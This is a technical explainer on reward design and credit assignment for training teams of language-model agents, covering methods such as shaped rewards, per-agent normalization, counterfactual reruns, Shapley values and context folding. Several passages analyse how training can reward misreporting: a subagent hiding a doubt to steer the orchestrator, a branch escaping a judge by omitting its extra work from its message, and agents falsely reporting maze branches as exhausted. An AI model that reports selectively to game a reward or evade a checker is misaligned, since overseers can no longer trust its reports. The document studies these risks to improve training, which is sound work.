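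A subagent's own reward can agree with the team's when the subtasks are separate. Suppose four subagents each fill a quarter of a table, the orchestrator copies their rows unchanged, and the final score is the share of correct cells. Every cell that a subagent gets right then raises both its own score and the team's. If two subagents work on the same quarter, they can share a score for it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a similar arrangement, in which agents that affect the same part of a system form a "subworld" and have essentially the same utility.

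When the condition is met, agents that maximize their private utilities well end up near a point where no agent could raise the world utility by changing alone. This may not be the best the team can do. In the game that Peshkin and colleagues describe, a team can be stuck at 5 points when 10 are available, because both players would have to change together.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers can add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a method called potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that gives a number to every state $s$. Whenever the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the learner receives an extra reward:

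$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the Forbes example, the potential could be 0.2 for each correct birth year found so far. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the team receives 0.2 when the subagent for China reports the right year and another 0.2 for the United States. The designer sets the potential to zero after the final answer, so the team then pays back 0.4. Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, everything cancels except the starting value:

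$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All attempts at the same task have the same starting value, so the extra rewards can't change which policy has the highest average score. A team can't gain by collecting facts and then answering badly. If every instance receives the final score and all the shaping rewards, the consistency condition also holds.

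Because of this cancellation, shaping has no effect in the version of GRPO described earlier. GRPO compares total scores within a group of attempts, and shaping adds the same constant to each total. Another training program might credit each token only with the rewards that come after it. The shaping rewards would then add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends only on the state before the token. They would act as a baseline, which may reduce noise but doesn't increase the reward for a right report relative to a wrong one. Shaping can help more when a program counts rewards for only a few steps and uses a critic to estimate the rest.

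The guarantee also no longer holds if a subagent's rewards stop when it returns its report. The subagent then has an ordinary subtask reward, because it keeps the 0.2 for a correct year without a later deduction and never receives the final score.

The subagent would still have the right incentive if the potential $\Phi(s)$ were the average final score that the team goes on to earn from state $s$. If only one subagent runs at a time, its reward is then the change in the team's expected score during its run. The ideal pseudo-rewards for the two doors in MAXQ work the same way.

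But to calculate this potential, the developer must predict how the orchestrator will use each report. If the subagent hides a doubt and this stops the orchestrator from making a confusing second search, the expected final score rises, and so does the subagent's reward. A reward that arrives as soon as the subagent finishes can therefore still train it to influence later events. To shorten the horizon, the developer has to exclude those events from the score itself.

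### The s³ experiment

The experiment with private numbers by Jha and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows what can happen when individual rewards don't count help given to teammates. Each team consists of four copies of one model that can message each other, with no orchestrator.

In the number task, where one agent has to submit all four agents' numbers in order, the shared reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right)$$

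$S$ is 1 if any agent submits the correct list and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of agents, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens agent $i$ wrote, and $L$ is each agent's limit of about 8,000 tokens. A failed team gets no penalty for its tokens, because a penalty would train failing teams to give up early.

An agent earns the individual reward only if its own list is correct, and the token penalty is the same. The training program compares the scores of 32 agents from eight teams that attempt the same problem, whereas with the shared reward it compares the eight team scores.

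In the second task, agents search separate copies of a maze with 391 rooms and 27 possible exits. Any agent could find the exit alone, and the first to reach it ends the search for the whole team. Agents can save effort by reporting dead ends and announcing which branch they are searching.

The number task used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the maze used the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning lasted 200 updates in both. Jha and colleagues then tested each final model on 32 problems that they had kept out of training, with six attempts per problem:

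| Training | Number task | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Shared reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Shared reward without messages | not tested | 70.3% |
| Best of four agents trained alone | not tested | 80.2% |

The gap between 93.2% and 12.5% is far too large to come from chance in testing, but each version was trained only once, so random variation between training runs is harder to rule out.

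Under the shared reward, agents learned to send their number to everyone once, before reading any messages. Most of the remaining failures happened because an agent that had received every number copied one wrongly. Late in training, about three quarters of the teams that failed under the individual reward had at least one agent that never sent a message. The imitation method trained the model to reproduce everything that successful teams wrote, including redundant messages, which may be why it improved less.

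Training with the individual reward didn't teach the agents to share their numbers, although all four have the same weights and would do better if they all shared. The text in which an agent sends its number gets an advantage based on that agent's own score, while the benefit appears in its teammates' scores. Sending a 50-token message also reduces a successful agent's reward by about 0.0004. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time and agents that sent messages 1.8%, although silent agents' teams succeeded less often. This is only a correlation, but it fits the pattern that the consistency condition rules out, in which a higher individual score accompanies a lower team score.

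The agents didn't seem to plan this. Late in training, those that never sent a message still mentioned intending to send their number in 47% of their turns, and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. Interruption was part of the problem. When a teammate's message interrupted an agent's first turn, 54% of agents never sent one themselves, compared with 16% of the others. The prompt told all agents that they shared a reward, even in the version where they didn't. A prompt that asks for cooperation is therefore not enough when the rewards favour something else.

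The maze result is weaker evidence for individual rewards than it seems. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues had trained the maze model on scripted examples in which agents announced their branches and reported dead ends. After that training, the agents already solved 84.9% of mazes, and reinforcement learning added only about five points with either reward. Agents trained with the individual reward still had these habits after 200 updates, but nobody tested whether they could have learned them from that reward alone. A longer run might have weakened the habits, because only the first agent to reach the exit earned the individual reward, and reporting a dead end can help a teammate get there first.

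Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial published the same month, reproduces the number task on a smaller scale and takes about five hours and $50 to run. It also used four copies of Qwen3-0.6B and a team reward with a penalty for tokens. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tutorial, gives the results. Over 75 updates, average success rose from 6.6% in the first five to 82.3% in the last five, and the trained model solved 26 of 32 held-out problems. Untrained teams that could choose the best of eight attempts reached 37.5% and used about 13 times as many tokens. A separate run with Hugging Face's TRL training library reached 60.9% on held-out problems after 50 updates. These runs support the finding that a shared reward can teach small models to exchange information, but they don't test the individual reward.

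### When a subtask reward is enough

If an orchestrator asked four subagents for their private numbers, rewarding each one for a correct report would encourage them to send the very message that agents in the number task stopped sending. The experiment is therefore evidence only against local scores that ignore what an instance contributes to the others.

Suppose a helpful action lowers a subagent's own score by $c$ and raises the team's average final score by $b$. Under a subtask reward alone, training discourages the action whenever $c$ is positive, however large $b$ is. If the reward gives a weight of $w_{\text{own}}$ to the subtask and $w_{\text{team}}$ to the final result, the action pays off when

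$$w_{\text{team}}\, b > w_{\text{own}}\, c$$

M-GRPO uses weights of 0.4 for the final answer and 0.5 for the judge's grade, so helping increases the subagent's reward if $b$ is more than 1.25 times $c$. In the example of the overfilled context, the shorter report lowers the subagent's grade by 0.2 and raises the final score by 1, so after weighting the subagent loses 0.1 and gains 0.4. When the conflict is this large, even a modest share of the final reward can be enough to favor helping, but it brings back some of the noise and the longer horizon.

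Rewarding a subagent only for its own subtask does not hurt the team's performance if the score covers everything the rest of the team needs from the subagent, and if the developer limits or penalizes whatever the subagent takes from the others. Looking up specified facts or filling separate rows of a table can meet both conditions if report length is limited. Writing a function can too, if the tests cover everything the rest of the program needs.

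A subagent's own reward is likely to fail when the subagent finds something important that the instruction didn't mention, such as two people with the same name. It is then in much the same position as an agent with a private number. Shared files and token budgets can also cause failures, because a subagent can raise its own score by using more than its share.

A local check could catch errors that a shared reward does not fully correct. In the maze, some agents trained with the shared reward reported a branch as exhausted after seeing half of it or less. The exit was in that branch 13% of the time. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Such reports became only slightly less common during training. A program could compare each report with the rooms its sender had visited, since reports from agents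 that had seen the whole branch were never wrong. It would have to reward true reports as well as penalize false ones, or agents could avoid the penalty by not reporting.

Before training with a subtask reward, developers can test it on recorded rollouts. They take two reports on the same subtask, one with a higher local score, and have the orchestrator finish the task several times with each, keeping everything else the same. They then compare the final scores. With ten runs per report and a success rate near one half, the difference for one pair has a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large for one pair to be useful. Averaging over 200 pairs reduces it to about 0.016. Developers should also look separately at pairs in which the higher-scoring report is much longer or leaves out a doubt, because a good overall average could hide failures there.

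## Dividing the final reward among roles and calls

Even if only the final result earns a reward, the training program can estimate how much each role, plan or message contributed and reinforce each one accordingly, instead of giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. Most of these estimates require rerunning parts of a rollout, so dividing the reward more finely usually takes more compute.

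### One advantage for every token

The coarsest method is the plain shared reward, which gives every token in a rollout the same GRPO advantage. It needs no runs beyond the group GRPO already uses. But Zhang argues informally that it has two weaknesses.

Credit assignment gets harder as the team grows and its rollouts contain more decisions. Zhang describes the final reward as spread over all these decisions, but GRPO gives every token the whole advantage. Each decision's effect instead shrinks relative to the noise from the others, as in the earlier comparison of small and large teams.

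The other weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether starting a subagent helped. If every rollout started one, there are no rollouts without one for comparison. Comparing rollouts that started one with rollouts that didn't can also mislead, because the orchestrator may have faced different situations. Suppose it starts an extra subagent only when the first reports conflict. If rollouts with the extra subagent succeed 40% of the time and the others 80%, the subagent looks harmful. But it helped if the rollouts with conflicting reports would have succeeded only 20% of the time without it.

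An orchestrator can still learn when to start subagents, as long as it sometimes tries both options in the same situation. But if it starts a subagent 99% of the time, all eight rollouts will start one in about 92% of groups of eight, and those groups provide no comparison.

When the reward is divided more finely, the most common unit is the whole agent. Zhang sorted 48 works by the smallest unit that gets its own training signal. That unit is an agent in 23 of them, an orchestrator's decision in eight, and a message in only two.

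### Separate normalization for each agent

The cheapest refinement changes only how the program turns the team's reward into an advantage. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, compare each agent's outputs only with that agent's other outputs:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$R_i$ is still the team's final reward. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ are taken over every output that agent $k$ wrote in the group, so if the agent wrote four outputs in a rollout, that rollout's reward counts four times.

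Normalizing rewards separately for each agent matters when an agent acts more often in some rollouts than in others. Suppose four of five rollouts for a question succeed. A search agent writes one query in each success and four in the failure, because the team keeps looking for an answer. The five rollouts have a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so GRPO gives the search agent's queries +0.5 in the successes and −2 in the failure. The agent's eight queries have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so separate normalization gives them +1 and −1.

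In plain GRPO, the mismatch multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient by about

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The factor is 2.125 in the example, and separate normalization reduces it to 1. Feng and colleagues argue that large values cause sudden jumps in the weights and make training unstable. In their search experiments, plain GRPO produced frequent spikes in the size of the gradients, especially for the search agent, and separate normalization removed most of them.

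They tested the method on two kinds of team. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes solutions and a verifier accepts them or asks for another attempt. In the search team, a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence and calls either a search agent or an answer agent. The table shows average accuracy over several benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question:

| Task and model size | Single agent | One network, GRPO | One network, Dr. MAS | Separate networks, GRPO | Separate networks, Dr. MAS |
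|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, 8B | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3B | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on search is relative. The average gain was 5.3 percentage points, and about three quarters of it came from the 7-billion-parameter team with separate networks. Under plain GRPO, this team stopped calling its search agent and fell far behind a single agent. The average gain in the other three search settings was about 1.8 points. In mathematics, the average gain over all four settings was 3.2 points, and no such collapse accounts for it.

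Feng and colleagues also tested each part of the normalization in the setting that had collapsed. Using each agent's own mean alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, using its own standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9%, and using both raised it to 43.8%. So the size of the updates seems to have mattered more than the baseline, at least where plain GRPO fails.

The method needs no extra runs, but it doesn't identify which agent caused a success or failure. In the four-rollout example with subagents A and B, each subagent writes one report per rollout, so the mean and standard deviation of its rewards are the same as the team's, and the advantages don't change. A's correct report in rollout 3 still gets an advantage of −1 because of B's mistake. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit across agents and turns remains an unsolved source of instability.

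### Branching at milestones and plans

A program can measure what a decision contributed by returning to it, making a different choice and checking how the rest of the task goes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, do this for an orchestrator that works in stages. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, such as finding both birth years, and writes a plan that divides it into subtasks for frozen subagents. After reading their results, it either proposes another milestone or answers. The method assigns credit to each milestone and each plan.

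For each question, the training program builds a set of trees:

1. It runs $B$ complete rollouts, each of which starts a tree.
2. It picks milestones or plans at random in each tree and keeps everything that happened before them.
3. It has the orchestrator make each chosen decision again, then runs the rest of the task from there. At a milestone, it replaces both the milestone and its plan. At a plan, it keeps the milestone.
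4. It repeats this for $E$ rounds.

With $N$ branches per tree in each round, this adds at most $B \times N \times E$ rollouts. For example, four starting rollouts with two branches in each of two rounds produce at most 16 more. Each takes less compute than a complete rollout because it reuses the earlier steps.

Suppose $n$ rollouts pass through a decision and $k$ of them succeed. Liu and colleagues don't use the success rate $k/n$ as the reward, because one success in one attempt is weaker evidence than four in four. They use the probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in the same number of attempts:

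$$R_{\text{perf}} = P(\psi_1 > \psi_0), \qquad \psi_1 \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\, n-k+1), \quad \psi_0 \sim \text{Beta}(1,\, n+1)$$

The two Beta distributions show how plausible each value of the two success rates is given the attempts, if all values were equally plausible beforehand. One success in one attempt gives a reward of 0.83. With four attempts, the reward is 0.50 for no successes, 0.78 for one, 0.92 for two, 0.98 for three and 0.996 for four. The first success adds 0.28 and the fourth only 0.02, so the reward separates hopeless decisions from workable ones but barely separates good decisions from excellent ones. It can also favour a plan that worked in two of four attempts (0.92) over one that worked in its only attempt (0.83).

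A second reward compares the cost of each decision with the cost of the alternatives tried at the same point. A third is 1 if the milestone or plan is well formed and the system can carry it out, and 0 otherwise. The program normalizes the three rewards separately and adds them with fixed weights.

Only the cost reward compares decisions that share the same history. For the other two rewards, the program compares all the milestones for a question with one another, and all the plans with one another. A milestone near the end of a rollout that has already gone well can therefore score highly regardless of its content. Branching averages out only some of the luck that follows a decision, so earlier luck can still affect these scores.

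The trained orchestrator beat the strongest baseline on each of seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as efficient on a measure that accounts for cost. These comparisons are between whole systems, so the gains also reflect the staged workflow and the cost reward. Liu and colleagues report ablations (tests that remove one component) in support of the branching.

For branching to address Zhang's point about starting subagents, the orchestrator has to make a different choice in the new branch. If it starts a subagent 99% of the time, it will usually start one there too.

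### Changing one field of the orchestrator's plan

A training program can instead force a specific change. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that writes its whole plan at the start as a structured file. Each entry lists an agent's duty, the other agents whose outputs it reads, and its capacity level, which determines the model it runs on.

After running the plan, the training program makes a copy that differs in one field. It removes a link between two agents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or lowers an agent's capacity by one level. It then runs the copy and compares the rewards:

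$$\Delta R = R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the original plan and $\tilde{y}$ is the copy. The reward includes a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for complicated plans. For example, a checker might read the solver's output in the original plan. If the answer is still correct when that link is removed, the simpler copy will usually earn more.

The program turns this comparison into an additional loss, which training tries to make small:

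$$J_{\text{cf}} = -\,w \log \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\, \text{sign}(\Delta R)\,[\,s(y) - s(\tilde{y})\,]\big)$$

The score $s$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the changed field, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference between the two scores. The weight $w$ grows with the size of $\Delta R$ up to a limit, and the program ignores very small differences. Training makes the better version of that field more likely, while GRPO still rewards or discourages the plan as a whole.

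Each test needs one extra run of the plan. A cache can reduce the extra computation, because agents that don't depend on the changed field would receive the same inputs. The extra runs happen only in training.

Compared with GRPO alone, the tests raised accuracy by 1.24 points on MMLU (general knowledge), 0.92 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.79 on AQuA (algebra). The gain on AQuA is only about two questions. The trained plans also used 15.5%, 10.2% and 31.7% fewer tokens on the three benchmarks, which is more convincing than the accuracy gains. But the version with GRPO alone ran fewer plans during training, so some of the improvement may come from running more plans.

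A single comparison can also be wrong if the agents' outputs vary from run to run. Suppose a link raises the success rate from 60% to 70%. If the two runs are independent, they give different results 46% of the time, and in 39% of those cases only the plan without the link succeeds. A cache helps with this too, since it keeps the unaffected agents' outputs the same.

All three kinds of change make a plan simpler, and none removes an agent. The comparisons can therefore show that a link doesn't help enough to justify keeping it, but they can't show that a useful link is missing. They also don't test whether the orchestrator should have started a subagent at all, so it still has to learn that through GRPO on whole plans.

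### Replacing one message

For finer credit, a program can replace a single message and run the rest of the task again. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes such a method, called C3. The program first runs some rollouts and records the context before each message. It then returns to a recorded context and has the same model write $n$ alternative messages. After each alternative it runs the task to the end at least once. With the same number of continuations for each, message $j$ gets the advantage

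$$A_j = \bar{R}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l \neq j} \bar{R}_l$$

where $\bar{R}_j$ is the average final reward after that message. The comparison leaves out the message's own result, so a good message doesn't raise the standard that it has to beat. Because all the alternatives follow the same history, earlier luck cancels exactly.

In rollout 3 of the four-rollout example, A was right, B was wrong and the team failed, so the shared reward gave both −1. The team would have failed whether A's report was right or wrong, so A's credit is 0. Correcting B's report turns the failure into a success, so when B's wrong report is compared with one right alternative, the wrong report gets −1 and the right one gets +1.

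The same test works in the other rollouts. The table shows each report's advantage when the program compares it with one report of the opposite kind:

| Rollout | A's report | B's report | Final score | Everyone's advantage under a shared reward | A's counterfactual credit | B's counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
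| 3 | right | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

B's results no longer reinforce or discourage A's behavior, even in a small group where B happens to fail mainly when A is right. But A still gets no reward for accuracy, because its errors don't affect the final score.

C3 can require a lot of compute. If a rollout contains ten messages and the program tries four alternatives for each, with two continuations per alternative, it needs 80 partial runs. Zhang warns that the compute required could grow with the square of the number of messages, since each replacement may change the messages that follow. A developer can avoid most of this compute by testing only the subagents' final reports. The searches are already in the recorded context, so the program only has to write a new report and run the steps that depend on it.

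Removing an agent's contribution is simpler than replacing it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits agent $k$ with

$$\Delta_k = R - R_{\neg k}$$

where $R_{\neg k}$ is the team's reward without that agent. In one of its teams, a "thinker" writes notes and a "solver" uses them to answer. The program also has the solver answer without the notes, which takes one extra solver run. The thinker gets 1 if only the answer with notes is correct, 0 if both answers are correct or both are wrong, and −1 if the notes spoil an answer that would have been correct.

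These methods depend on being able to run part of the task again. That may be impossible if a subagent has sent an email, and a website may have changed by the second visit. Saved tool responses help only while the new run asks for the same things. A language model can instead estimate what would have happened. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes two such methods:

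- HCAPO has a model read a completed rollout and write alternative continuations for each turn.
- CriticSearch gives a frozen model the whole rollout and the correct answer, and that model grades each search turn. Training became faster and more stable on questions that need several steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends treating model-based replacements as proxy estimates unless developers have calibrated them against real restarts. The model that makes the estimate may share the trained model's blind spots. For example, it may rate a confident report as more useful than the orchestrator would have.

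### Shapley values

Assigning credit by removing one agent at a time gives odd results when agents need each other or duplicate each other's work. Suppose a task earns a reward of 1 only if two subagents both return their reports. Removing either subagent drops the reward to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2. If instead both find the same fact and either report is enough, removing one changes nothing and both get a credit of 0.

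Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, always add up to the team's gain. They treat the agents as joining the team one at a time and average each agent's contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{o} \big[\, v(P_i^o \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^o) \,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $P_i^o$ is the set of agents that join before agent $i$ in order $o$, and $v$ is the final reward that a given set of agents would earn. When the task needs both subagents, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets one half. When either report is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again gets one half.

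The second result shows that a fair division isn't always a good training signal. The team could drop either subagent without losing anything, yet both get credit for their duplicate work. The problem is worse when subagents interfere with each other. Suppose either report alone would lead to a correct answer, but together they overflow the orchestrator's context and the team fails. Whichever subagent joins first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0. Removing either one would make the team succeed, so $\Delta_k$ correctly gives each of them −1.

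SHARP, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, applies Shapley values to language model agents and combines them with rewards for tool use. Computing exact values for $n$ agents requires the reward of every possible set of agents, which is $2^n$ rewards, or 1,024 for ten agents. SHARP estimates the values from random samples, but twenty random orders of ten agents can still require about 180 extra runs.

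SHARP also assumes a fixed set of agents, but an orchestrator can start more during the task. If the program removes one subagent's report, the orchestrator may start a replacement, and the first subagent will then seem to have contributed nothing. If the program prevents the replacement, it measures a team that wouldn't exist in practice. Zhang lists Shapley values for changing teams as an open problem.

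### Better credit with the same horizon

The thinker's credit meets the condition for a baseline given earlier, because the thinker's notes can't influence an answer that the solver writes without them. Subtracting $R_{\neg k}$ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R_{\neg k})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\big]$$

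C3 meets the condition too, because it compares each message only with other messages. On average, both methods push the model toward a higher team reward, as the plain shared reward does, but with less noise. The objective is still the team's result, so a subagent's horizon still extends to the checker's verdict.

With more accurate credit, a subagent can learn to steer the orchestrator in fewer rollouts. Suppose the subagent for China writes four alternative reports in the same context. Two mention a doubt about the source and two leave it out. The orchestrator answers correctly 60% of the time after reading the doubt and 80% of the time without it, because the doubt leads it into a confusing second search. C3 then gives the reports without the doubt an average advantage of +0.13 and the others −0.13. A shared reward also favors leaving out the doubt, but mistakes by the other subagents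 can hide this for many rollouts.

The other methods change the objective somewhat. E3-ORCH's performance reward gives much more weight to the first success than to later ones, COLLATOR's reward depends on token use and the complexity of the plan, and Shapley values give weight to teams that never ran. But all of them still use the final answer, so a subagent's horizon extends past its report.

### Choosing a method

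Separate normalization by agent is a sensible first step when roles act different numbers of times, since it costs no extra runs. Changing one field of the plan or branching takes the same number of extra runs for any size of team, but testing every subagent or calculating exact Shapley values takes more as the team grows. The table gives the extra runs needed for each original rollout:

| Method | 5 subagents | 20 subagents |
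|---|---|---|
| Separate normalization by agent | 0 | 0 |
| Changing one field of the plan | 1 | 1 |
| Two branches in each of two rounds | 4 | 4 |
| Removing each subagent once | 5 | 20 |
| Four alternative reports for each subagent | 20 | 80 |
| Exact Shapley values | 31 | 1,048,575 |

With a handful of subagents, it is often practical to test each report. In larger teams, the program can test a few randomly chosen subagents in each rollout, which works best if they all share weights. Milestones are another option, because their number depends on the stages of the task, not on how many subagents work in parallel. Exact Shapley values are practical only for very small teams, and even there they make most sense when developers want to explain who contributed as well as train the team.

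The cost of each run matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a complete rollout costs $2, but finishing one from the saved reports costs 20 cents. Testing four alternative reports for each of five subagents then costs about $4, plus the cost of writing the reports. The same money would buy two more complete rollouts, which would provide information about every role. A fair test compares a credit method with plain GRPO on the same total budget. If subagents often start other work that the program has to repeat, the extra rollouts may be a better use of the money.

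Intermediate checks can reduce the compute needed for reruns. If a program can check birth years against stored answers, the developer can use it to find failed rollouts with exactly one wrong report and test that report first. To keep the reward tied to the team's result, the developer should use the check only to choose which reports to test, and calculate credit from the final scores. Using the check as the reward takes less compute, but the result is a subtask reward. C3 also works without checks, because it needs only a score for the final answer.

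Some developers will want to combine methods, for example by crediting an orchestrator's decision to start a subagent separately from the report that followed. Zhang warns that this can count the same success twice, and found no published method that divides the reward exactly across several levels. If the roles share weights, the double counting affects both. Before a long training run, a developer can estimate the effects of a few dozen decisions by rerunning each one many times, then check whether the combined credit, which takes less compute, ranks them in the same order.

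## Context folding and recursive self-calls: one agent or several

Dividing a reward among roles assumes that a team has distinct members, but a model can also delegate to itself by opening a side branch in its context or calling itself on part of a long input. Developers often describe such a system as one agent that manages its context well, although it can be trained in almost the same way as an orchestrator with subagents.

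### How context folding works

In context folding, which Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, a model has one tool that opens a branch and another that returns from it. On the Forbes question, with invented token counts, it could work like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes a plan in its main thread, which now holds 4,000 tokens.
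2. It opens a branch with the instruction to find the highest-ranked person from China and their birth year.
3. It carries on inside the branch, where it can still read the whole main thread. The searches and web pages add 30,000 tokens.
4. It returns a 200-token message with the name and the year.
5. The system removes the branch's text and adds the message to the main thread, which now holds about 4,200 tokens.
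6. The model opens a second branch for the United States, then compares the two years and answers.

The second branch can read the first one's message, which a subagent working in parallel could not do. A branch can't open further branches. In symbols, the probability of a whole attempt $\tau$ at question $q$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \prod_i \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i})\big)$$

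where $a_i$ is what the model writes at step $i$ and $\tau_{<i}$ is everything before it. The rule $\mathcal{F}$ replaces each finished branch with its message.

### FoldGRPO: one objective for the main thread and its branches

Sun and colleagues train the main thread and the branches together, with a version of GRPO they call FoldGRPO. For each question, the model makes $G = 8$ attempts, and training maximizes

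$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |\tau_i|} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|} \min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

The inner sum covers every token the model wrote, in the main thread or in a branch. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, given the folded context. The clip limits the update, as in other versions of GRPO. What is new is that each token has its own score $S_{i,t}$:

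$$S_{i,t} = \min\big(1,\, \max(0,\, R_i + Q_{i,t})\big), \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{S_{i,t} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, as before. $Q_{i,t}$ is a penalty on individual tokens, a kind of process reward. Sun and colleagues added it because, with the final reward alone, the model did long searches in the main thread and kept working in a branch after finishing its subtask. $Q_{i,t}$ is zero except in these cases:

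- Main-thread tokens get −1 once the main thread fills more than half of the context limit, unless they belong to a turn that opens a branch.
- All tokens in a branch get −0.2 if the branch did work outside its assignment. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judges this from the instruction and the returned message.
- Tokens in a failed tool call get −1.

Because each score is kept between 0 and 1, these penalties have no effect on a failed attempt, which already scores 0. If four of eight attempts succeed, a branch in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1 if it kept to its assignment and +0.6 if it strayed, so training still reinforces the straying. The advantage for a branch that strayed turns negative only when more than 80% of the attempts succeed (with seven out of eight, it is −0.23). The judge also doesn't see the branch's work, so a branch can avoid the penalty by leaving the extra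 work out of its message.

The experiments used Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified:

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One long context, trained with GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary whenever the context is full, trained with GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, before reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 49.2% |
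| Folding, trained with GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, trained with FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The long-context agent could hold 327,000 tokens, and the folding agent only 32,000. The penalties added about eight correct answers on each benchmark, which could be partly luck. Their effect on behaviour is much clearer. On BrowseComp-Plus, plain GRPO lengthened the main thread from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and fewer attempts finished within the context limit. With FoldGRPO, the main thread shrank to 7,800 tokens, and 90% of branches kept to their subtask, compared with 76% under plain GRPO. The model therefore learned to answer more questions from a shared final reward, but did not learn to delegate neatly from it.

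Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could run several branches at once. It read more pages (110 instead of 80) but scored about the same, at 61.3%.

### FoldAct's objection

In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) object that such methods treat a summary like any other action, although a summary replaces what the model can see rather than adding to it, as a search does. If an update makes the summaries worse, later steps start from worse information and score lower, and the next update trains the model on those poor attempts.

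They overstate the problem when they say this violates a core assumption of reinforcement learning because the distribution of observations changes with the policy. The assumption is that the rule that turns actions into observations stays fixed. The observations change whenever the policy does, since a model that learns to write better search queries will see better pages. Replacing old text with a summary is a fixed rule, so the result by Schulman and colleagues on random choices and fixed rules still gives the right gradient. In practice, training can still become unstable, much as it can in co-training, because the model's way of writing summaries and its way of using them change at the same time.

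Their other complaint is about proportions. If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they get only about 10% of the training signal, although everything afterwards depends on them. FoldAct therefore computes separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first two losses each use their own tokens and advantages. A summary receives a reward of 0.2 if the task succeeds and the model used the summary, and a penalty of 0.2 if the model wrote it with no information to summarize. The reward depends on the final result, so separating the losses doesn't shorten the summary's horizon. The consistency term trains the model to act on a summary as it would on the full history.

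Without the consistency term, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 173 after a long stretch of repetitive output, but it stayed stable when the term was included. Shao and colleagues don't report a run with one loss for both kinds of token, so their experiments can't show how much using separate losses helped.

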